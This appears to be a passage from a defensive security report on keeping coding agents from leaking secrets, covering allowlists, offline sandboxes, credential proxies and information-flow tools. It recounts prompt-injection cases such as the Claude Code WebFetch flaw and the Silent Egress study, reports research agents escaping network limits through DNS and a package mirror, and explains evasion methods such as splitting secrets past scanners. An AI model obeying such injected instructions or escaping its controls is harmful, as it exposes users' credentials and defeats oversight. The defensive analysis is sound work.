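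This protection also depends on where the install command is placed. Anthropic suggests running `npm install` from a session-start hook if the project needs it both locally and in the cloud. The session has read its environment variables by then, so a malicious install script could probably read them too, though the allowlist would still apply.

Whether a limit on outbound traffic stops malware from sending data can depend on when the malware starts, as two malicious versions of LiteLLM show. In version 1.82.7, the malware started when something loaded the infected file. If nothing did so during setup in Codex cloud, the malware could start only in the offline phase, when it could read environment variables but not send them to its server. The malware in version 1.82.8 could start whenever Python did. If a setup script installed that version with one pip command and then ran another in the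 same environment, the second command would start the malware while the network was still open.

Caching can keep a bad package version in use after the registry has removed it. Codex saves installed files for up to 12 hours and Claude Code for about seven days, so that later tasks start faster. On Codex's business plans, users of the same environment share a cache, so the bad version could also reach a colleague's task. But caching also reduces the number of installs, which gives an agent fewer chances to pick up a bad release. After an attack, developers need to clear the cache as well as fix the lockfile.

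It is safer to download the packages with install scripts turned off, close the network, and only then run any install scripts the project needs. For Python, pip should also accept only wheels. Packages whose scripts fetch more files, such as browsers for testing, will fail unless someone supplies those files in advance.

### No network at all

The strictest setting blocks all network access for the agent's commands, so everything they need must be installed beforehand. Malware then can't send data directly to an outside server, whatever address or method it uses. The developer also doesn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar hostname is safe.

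Being offline can also stop malware from starting properly. For example, ChainDrop would have failed on an offline machine that didn't already have Bun. A piped install script would also fail, because curl couldn't fetch it.

Many programming tasks, such as fixing a bug, reorganizing code, or running tests against a local database, don't need an internet connection. The *Internet Access* documentation for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, recommends the most restrictive access level for tasks that don't require external dependencies. Even at that level, the agent has enough network access to clone repositories and open pull requests.

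Without network access, an agent can't add or update a dependency, download a container image, run tests against a live service, or check the registry for known vulnerabilities. It can still read documentation if the harness provides a separate search tool. For example, Codex's default search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, even when the agent's commands have no network access.

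This setting rules out the running example, in which the developer wants the agent to install the project's packages. Somebody has to install them earlier on a connected machine, and that step carries the same risks. But that machine doesn't need the GitHub token or the cloud key, and it can be restricted to installing from a mirror with a waiting period.

A "no network" setting rarely applies to the whole system. In a Claude Code cloud session set to "None", the harness can still contact Anthropic's model and GitHub, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. The agent's finished work also leaves the sandbox. If malware writes a secret into a project file and the agent pushes that file to a public repository, the secret leaks without a direct connection to the attacker.

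OpenAI uses a similar approach for models still in development. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models practice on a stored copy of the web. This suits training because researchers can prepare the pages in advance, but it is less practical for a developer's agent, which may need a package released yesterday.

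Keeping such a system offline has also been difficult. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026) reports that a research agent reached an outside chatbot in September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that turns hostnames into numerical addresses. OpenAI has since strengthened its controls, but it still needs some outside connections to run and monitor experiments.

Shared internal services can also let data past limits on outbound traffic. For example, if an otherwise offline agent can reach a package mirror, an attacker who takes control of the mirror could use its internet connection to send data out, so the mirror needs scrutiny too. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it had removed potentially vulnerable shared internal services from its research environments.

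## How can data still leave when only approved destinations are allowed?

An allowlist limits which servers can receive data, but the harm from a leak depends on who can read the data on those servers. In the running example, the list has to include github.com because the agent clones and pushes code there. Even if the developer has only their own repository in mind, that entry covers every account on the site, including one an attacker has just opened.

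Data can leave through most hosts that a coding agent needs, because anyone, including an attacker, can open an account with a package registry, a cloud service or an AI provider. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out. Codex cloud's preset list of allowed domains includes the code hosts GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge, as well as the main package registries.

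Even strict environments tend to allow many destinations. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under restrictions derived from US government security controls. Its "high" setting blocks all destinations by default except 205 domains and the address of the AI company whose agent is being tested. No developer could find out who can read the data uploaded to all of them.

### Uploads to shared hosts

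The simplest leak is an upload to an account that the attacker controls on an approved host. ChainDrop and the worms before it could store stolen data in GitHub repositories, and *Unveiling Malicious Logic* describes Python malware that sends stolen data through Slack, Discord or Telegram. Companies commonly allow these services, so the traffic looks like ordinary work. An attacker's own server receives data more dependably, but defenders may already know its address.

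AI providers are shared hosts too. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company Prompt Armor had moved files from Anthropic's agent Cowork into a stranger's account. The files went through Anthropic's own address, which was on the agent's allowlist.

Companies can narrow this route by restricting accounts as well as hosts. For GitHub, a company's proxy adds a line to each request that lists the organizations whose accounts are allowed, and GitHub refuses requests from any other account. According to GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025), the list can hold up to 20 organizations and applies to the website, the API and Git. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes the same method for Claude, covering API keys as well as ordinary logins.

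The proxy has to decrypt traffic to add that line, and GitHub's version works only with company-managed accounts, so the lone developer in the running example couldn't use it. The check also looks only at who owns an account, so malware that used an employee's own GitHub token would pass. Whether outsiders could then read the data would depend on what the company lets that employee publish. Each host also has to offer such a feature, and many hosts on a company's list of 205 domains won't.

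### Data inside the address of a request

Limiting an agent to read-only requests blocks ordinary uploads, but the address of a request can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of every page someone requests and commonly logs it. Anyone who can read that log can read any data in the address. The user may not notice, because an agent can make such a request in the background, for example to load an image.

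OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it insufficient, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. If a tool checks only the first address, it can approve a request that ends on an attacker's server. This is less of a problem for a proxy outside the sandbox, which receives the redirected request as a new connection and checks its host too.

OpenAI checks the exact address before the agent fetches a page automatically. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public pages. If the address is in the index, the agent can fetch the page. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. An address containing the developer's GitHub token would fail this check unless somebody had already published the token.

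This works well for a tool that reads web pages, but it has no effect on an install script, which makes its own requests without using that tool.

### A flaw in Claude Code

An entry on an approved list can be too broad. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw, made public on June 23, 2026, that involved WebFetch, the tool Claude Code uses to read web pages. Anthropic had pre-approved all of huggingface.co for this tool. People publish AI models and datasets on that site, so the approval also covered files in an attacker's own repositories.

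An attacker first had to inject a prompt into the session, which the README in the running example could have contained. The prompt could then make Claude Code request the attacker's files on Hugging Face in a way that leaked session data, such as local files or environment variables. The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 through 2.1.162.

A strict allowlist for shell commands would not have helped, because WebFetch follows separate rules. A developer who wants to limit outbound data therefore has to check the allowlist for each tool that can reach the network.

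Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary severity score of 5.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.1. Red Hat judged that the attack was complex and required some action by the user, and the database disagreed on both points. Both rated the possible loss of confidential data as high.

Red Hat attributes the flaw to a missing restriction on paths. A network proxy can enforce such a restriction only if it decrypts traffic.

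### Name lookups and published packages

A program can also leak data through DNS lookups, without connecting to a forbidden host. When the program looks up a hostname, DNS may forward the name to a server run by the domain's owner. If the name contains data, the owner receives it even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed.

The remedy is to stop programs in the sandbox from making their own DNS lookups. The early version of Docker's sandbox blocked direct UDP traffic, which ordinary lookups use, and had the proxy find addresses instead. If the policy refuses unlisted hosts, the proxy can reject a name before any lookup happens. Limits that filter only web traffic may still let data out through DNS lookups.

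An agent that installs packages has to reach a registry, and a program could use that access to publish a package containing stolen data for the attacker to download. Removing the developer's publishing token doesn't prevent this, because the program could publish from the attacker's own account.

A read-only rule for the registry blocks such uploads. Replacing the public registry on the agent's allowlist with a company mirror that only serves packages is better still.

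### Splitting a secret into pieces

Some companies also scan outgoing requests for anything that looks like a password or key. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied how splitting a secret affects such scans. They ran an agent on their own machine with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put a made-up secret in the model's context. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

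The researchers varied where the instruction appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user gave no sign of the attack.

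| Average result | Secret sent whole | Secret sent in four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contacted the attacker's server | 99% | 77% |
| First request recognizably contained secret data | 97% | 26% |

The second row is the basis for the paper's claim that splitting reduces visible leakage by 73 percent. The exact number is doubtful because the rate for split secrets falls to 16 percent when the researchers count the first three requests. By their own definition, the rate can only stay level or rise as they count more requests.

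The reasoning behind the claim is sound, however. A scanner that examines one request at a time looks for a telling word, such as "password", or for a long string that seems random. One of the filters in the study measured randomness as Shannon entropy and raised an alarm above 4 bits per character. A string of *n* characters can reach at most log₂ *n* bits per character, so a four-character piece can't score above 2, however random the original key was. Lan and colleagues tested their filters only against whole secrets, so they didn't measure how many split ones would have got through.

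Splitting the data made the attack less reliable in this experiment, probably because a small model easily loses track of several steps. Malware inside a package wouldn't have that difficulty, because it is an ordinary program that can send hundreds of pieces as reliably as four.

Lan and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across several requests and limiting the number of requests per session. They also propose marking everything from a web page as tainted and tracking which later requests it influenced. The system could then block a request because of where the instruction came from, even if the data looked harmless. They did not build this, and it would apply to the model's own tool calls rather than to programs that an install starts.

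A separate test with whole secrets compared defenses in 30 runs each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages lowered the attack's success rate from 100 to 67 percent. Labeling the page as untrusted made no difference, and doing both lowered the rate to 57 percent. A domain allowlist lowered it to zero, although the model still tried to send the secret every time.

This is good evidence that an allowlist works against an attacker's own server, whatever the model does. The researchers put that server on a domain that no sensible list would include, so the test doesn't cover shared hosts. They acknowledge that attackers could get around a list through compromised websites or redirects on trusted ones. The leak rates come from one small model with a minimal prompt and the secret in plain view. Current commercial models may well resist more of these instructions. The study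 didn't cover name lookups.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who needs to run someone else's program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. A developer who installs a stranger's package faces much the same confinement problem. Lampson also noted that leaks are harder to deal with than bad work because they generally leave no sign, whereas bad work leaves wrong results as evidence.

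Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds. Each has a rough equivalent for a coding agent.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A repository or package on an approved host |
| Legitimate | The bill for using the program, which its owner receives | The address of a permitted request |
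| Covert | The program's effect on how fast the computer runs | The timing or number of permitted requests |

Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program is enough to prevent every leak. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, and it would also stop an agent from installing packages. His second, less strict rule allows a confined program to call another program that is also confined or that the customer trusts.

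To trust the second program, the customer must believe that it won't leak the data or help the first program leak it. GitHub can't meet this standard for an outsider's package, however well it runs its servers, because the service exists to pass files between people. A company's own package mirror comes closer, but it has to withstand a program that is trying to get out. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through the package mirror meant to keep them off it, according to OpenAI (2026) and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

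Lampson proposed that the customer should decide everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels. For example, if the customer works out the bill in advance, the program can't hide a message in it. OpenAI's index of public pages does part of this for web addresses, since the agent can't compose its own. A proxy could do the same for installs by permitting only the exact files in a reviewed lockfile.

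The program could still leak data through its choice of which permitted file to request, and when. Preventing this would require fixing the order and timing of every request, which Lampson expected to add a lot of overhead. As a less demanding alternative, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much data the channel can carry.

### How little a key needs

A limit of this kind protects a secret much less than it protects a large file. If a program can request either of two permitted addresses, and an attacker can observe which one it chose, each request carries one bit, so a 256-bit key takes 256 requests. With *N* permitted addresses, each request carries log₂ *N* bits, so the key takes 256 / log₂ *N* requests.

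| Permitted addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 256 | 8 | 32 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 16 |

These are minimums, because the program has to send extra bits to correct errors if some observations are unreliable. Lampson pointed out, though, that a message can get through a very noisy channel given enough time. It is harder for an attacker to observe the requests at all, and on a well-run host it may be impossible. But the number alone would not make 256 requests suspicious, since an install that adds 154 packages may already involve 154 downloads.

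If the proxy allows one request per second and each still carries one bit, sending the key takes a little over four minutes. Sending a one-megabyte file, which is eight million bits, takes about three months. A tight rate limit can therefore protect a customer database or a large body of source code fairly well, but it does little to protect a single key.

Limiting how much data each request can carry also makes leaks easier to notice, because a program has to make more requests to send the same data, and each one can leave an entry in a log. A few hundred requests that no install explains would look strange on a machine that should contact only a package mirror. They might go unnoticed on a machine with 205 approved domains, especially if the log records only hosts and totals, as the one in Docker's early version did. An unusual count for github.com in such a log could come from ordinary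 work.

### The finished work as a way out

Suppose the developer closes all of these routes, so that the agent can reach nothing except the company's package mirror. The agent's work still has to leave the sandbox, or there would be no point in doing it. If that work includes a bad dependency, malicious code leaves with it:

1. An import fails, and the agent adds a malicious package to the project's manifest and lockfile.
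2. The package's code runs in the sandbox but finds no way to send anything out. It does nothing visible, and the tests pass.
3. The agent commits both files, and the developer merges the change.
4. The company's build server installs everything in the lockfile and runs the package there, with whatever secrets and network access the server has.
5. The company deploys the program, and the package runs in production, where it may be able to read customers' data.

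The malware gets further chances to steal secrets, on machines that may hold more valuable ones than the developer's laptop, without any stolen data leaving the agent's sandbox.

If a commit counts as a delayed call to another program, Lampson's second rule applies, and the build server needs to be confined too because it runs what the confined agent produced.

OpenAI advises developers to always review Codex's output and work log. The relevant lines for this kind of leak are in the manifest and the lockfile, which people tend to skip, so a reviewer who reads only the source code would approve the malware without seeing it.

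Reviewers can also miss problems, so the machines that handle the code after review need their own limits. The build server can apply a waiting period to the versions in the lockfile, and it can run tests without stored secrets, as Backstage's test jobs did during the ChainDrop attack.

Production servers can often have a much shorter allowlist than the agent. A web server with its packages already installed may need to contact only its database and a few outside services, not GitHub or a package registry. If the company blocks everything else, malware that waited for production would have fewer shared hosts to send data through than it had in the sandbox.

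## Can secrets be kept out of reach of the code an agent installs?

Another approach is to assume that harmful code will run and find a way out, and to remove anything worth stealing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them, whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

Anthropic doesn't leave this to the model, and an internal test from February 2026 shows why. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud keys and send its contents to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so there was little to mark them as untrustworthy.

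In the running example, the developer can leave out the cloud key, which the agent doesn't need. For agents that do need one, Willison recommends a key to a non-production account with a strict spending limit. The GitHub token is harder to leave out because the agent uses it to push code.

### A placeholder instead of the token

A proxy outside the sandbox can add the token to the agent's requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in its sandboxes. The developer stores the GitHub token in the laptop's keychain, and the sandbox receives only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent opens a pull request, the following happens:

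1. The agent sends a request to `api.github.com` with the placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The proxy, which runs on the laptop, intercepts the request and checks whether the host is on the list for the GitHub token.
3. It gets the real token from the keychain and writes it over the placeholder.
4. It forwards the request to GitHub and passes the answer back to the sandbox.

A malicious install script that copies every environment variable gets the word `proxy-managed`, which is useless on any other machine.

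Docker argues that the Nx malware would have found nothing to steal in such a sandbox, which also hides the developer's home directory. Its demonstration supports only part of that claim, because it just prints one environment variable and shows the placeholder. Code in the sandbox can still read a `.env` file in the project folder.

Some credentials may have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a setup in which code in the sandbox can read the key that connects it to OpenAI, but that key can't authorize anything else.

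### What harmful code can do through the proxy

Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, writes that an agent needs to use a credential but doesn't need to hold it. Malware often doesn't need to hold it either, because it can send its own request to `api.github.com` and the proxy will add the token just as it does for the agent. The documentation of Infisical, which sells a similar proxy, includes a command that sends only a placeholder for the token, "and GitHub still answers as you".

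The worms described earlier stored stolen data in new GitHub repositories, and malware could do the same through the proxy if the token allows it. SSH keys have a similar weakness in Docker's sandbox, which lets programs, including malicious ones, request signatures from a key on the laptop without reading the key.

The proxy still limits the damage, because the attacker can't take the token and use it after the sandbox shuts down. This matters because victims are often slow to replace stolen secrets. Docker cites an analysis by the security company GitGuardian, which counted 2,349 distinct secrets stolen in the Nx attack and found more than 1,100 still valid.

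A proxy can also stop malware from using an attacker's account. After researchers moved files out of Cowork with an API key from someone else's account, Anthropic added a proxy that forwards requests to the Anthropic API only if they carry the session's own token.

The risk also depends on where in a request the proxy inserts the secret. Docker has an experimental option that replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host, for services that expect the key outside the usual header. If that host lets users publish text, malware could post a document containing the placeholder, and the proxy would fill in the real key.

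### Tokens for one repository and one action

Malware can use a token it can't read, so the token's permissions matter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, GitHub credentials never enter the machine that runs a Claude Code cloud session. But if a developer connects with the token from GitHub's command-line tool, the session can access every repository that token covers, according to Anthropic's *Web quickstart*.

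A GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions, can limit what a coding agent's token can do. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the token its coding agent uses to push code can do only what both the user's and the app's permissions allow.

A proxy can restrict actions further. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a policy that lets an agent read data through GitHub's API but not write it. Loganathan's proxy can add a token only to requests for certain paths. In the running example, the developer could combine such rules so that the token works only for pushing to the project's own repository.

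Malware could still push to that repository, for example to plant a hook like ChainDrop's or, if the repository is public, to leak stolen data.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak. The Nx attackers made private repositories public two days after the original theft, when a one-hour token would have expired. A short lifetime helps much less against a worm like ChainDrop, which published its first infected package within about three minutes. It also doesn't stop malware that acts through a proxy, because the proxy keeps fetching new tokens while the sandbox runs.

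### Installing packages away from private data

The developer can also separate the installation from everything private:

1. Start an empty container and copy in only the manifest and the lockfile.
2. Install the packages there, with network access to a registry or mirror. Any install scripts run without access to the source code, the GitHub token or the laptop's files.
3. Copy the installed packages into the sandbox that holds the project, and delete the container.
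4. Turn off the sandbox's network access before the agent runs the project.

The last step is essential because malicious code in the copied packages can still run on import. An install script could also have altered other packages in the same folder. The lockfile's hashes don't expose such changes because npm checks them against the downloaded archives, not the unpacked files.

Codex cloud runs the setup script and then the agent in the same container. According to OpenAI, it clones the repository before the setup script runs, so an install script can also read private source code while the network is open. OpenAI suggests saving environment variables for the agent in `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file. A malicious install script could write to that file too, and its code would then run again while the agent works.

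Separate installation is inconvenient when an import fails and the agent needs another package, because it has to request a new installation instead of running `npm install` itself.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls the content can make such an agent steal the data, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

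Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for each session. An agent may have at most two of three properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, since it also covers harm such as deleting a database.

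Both frameworks address prompt injection, but their reasoning also applies to malicious packages. A package is untrusted content that can steal data without manipulating the model.

| What the agent gives up | What it would mean in the running example | Can the agent finish the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It uses only text and packages from known authors | No, because strangers wrote the project and its dependencies |
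| Private data | It works without the tokens, the cloud key or private files | Yes, if the project is public, but it can't push its changes |
| A way to send data out | It works offline | Yes, if the packages are already installed, but it can't push its changes |

In Meta's own example, a coding agent works on a company's internal systems but gives up untrusted content, using a filter that admits only data from trusted authors. That restriction is hard to reconcile with installing public packages, since even an average npm package brings in code from dozens of maintainers.

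Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three to remove. In the running example, though, access to private data is easier to remove. The developer can let the agent set up the project without any credentials, then review the changes and push them from outside the sandbox.

An agent working on a company's confidential code has to read it, so it can't do without access to private data. For such cases, Meta allows a one-way switch in which the agent first uses the internet without private data, then gets access to the data once it can no longer communicate externally. Installing packages in a separate step follows the same order.

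### Supervision when an agent needs all three

Meta's rule permits all three properties under supervision, but people supervise an agent's commands poorly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The model that reviews actions in auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous ones.

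Anthropic also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. An Anthropic employee described the result as "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a command that downloads malware instead. He doesn't see how any reviewing model could stop this. His example closely resembles the bad install instructions that agents often followed in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

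### Blocking data according to where it came from

A finer-grained method lets an agent have all three properties but checks each attempt to send data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that tracks what every command has read.

Flowsh gives each file and network source two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. A command takes on the strictest combination of the labels on everything it has read, so one untrusted input makes its output untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive the output of a command that read both.

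By default, a command may send data if all its inputs were trusted, or if the destination is allowed to read all of them. Suppose the agent has read the stranger's README and runs `npm install`, and the cloud key is in a file that only the developer may read:

1. The install starts with the label "untrusted", because the README has already influenced the agent.
2. An install script opens the file with the cloud key. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records this, and Flowsh adds the file's restriction to the command.
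3. The script tries to contact the attacker's server. A proxy checks the labels and blocks the request, because the command is untrusted and the server may not read the key.
4. The agent learns which destination Flowsh blocked and can ask the developer to allow it.

Encrypting the key or splitting it into pieces doesn't help the script, because Flowsh bases its decision on what the command has read, not on what the request contains. It also holds back file changes until the command ends, and asks before letting untrusted data alter protected files such as Git hooks.

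Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and coding tasks of their own and 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. They also built 19 prompt injection attacks and assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output once the model had read the injected text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

| Protection | Own tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed | Successful attacks |
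|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 78% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox modeled on Claude Code's settings | 76% | 65% | 3 of 39 |
| Read-only files, network limited to package registries | 47% | 2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 59% | 62% | 0 of 40 |

On the researchers' own tasks, Flowsh failed only on those that combined untrusted input with confidential data, which is the kind of task the warning about the lethal trifecta concerns. It completed 6 of 27 such runs and all 24 others.

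With an ideal approver, who rejected every attack and allowed everything else, Flowsh completed 88 percent of the researchers' own tasks and 68 percent of Terminal-Bench. It needed about one approval per completed task on the researchers' set and fewer than one per two completed tasks on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic's study suggests that real approvers would do worse. Flowsh also took 17 to 34 percent longer than the unprotected agent and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

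Another drawback is that Flowsh stops all background processes when a command ends. An agent couldn't start a web server with one command and test it with the next, as it might in the running example.

None of the 19 attacks came through a package registry, and the researchers labeled registries as trusted. With those settings, a hijacked package could send confidential data anywhere if the developer was working on a trusted project and the agent had read nothing untrusted. Labeling registries as untrusted would prevent this, but Flowsh would then block more legitimate work or ask for more approvals.

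Confidential source code is still hard to protect, even with this kind of tracking. Flowsh treats all of github.com as one destination, so a rule that lets the agent push private code there also lets malware send it to an attacker's repository.

Argus, a system described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), also checks requests to approved hosts. When a process reads a sensitive file, Argus marks the process, and the mark spreads to the agent and all its later commands for the rest of the session. Any request a marked process makes to an approved host goes to an automatic auditor, along with a list of the sensitive files involved. If the developer classified the source code itself as sensitive, almost every request would go to the auditor, which would have to tell an ordinary push from a theft.
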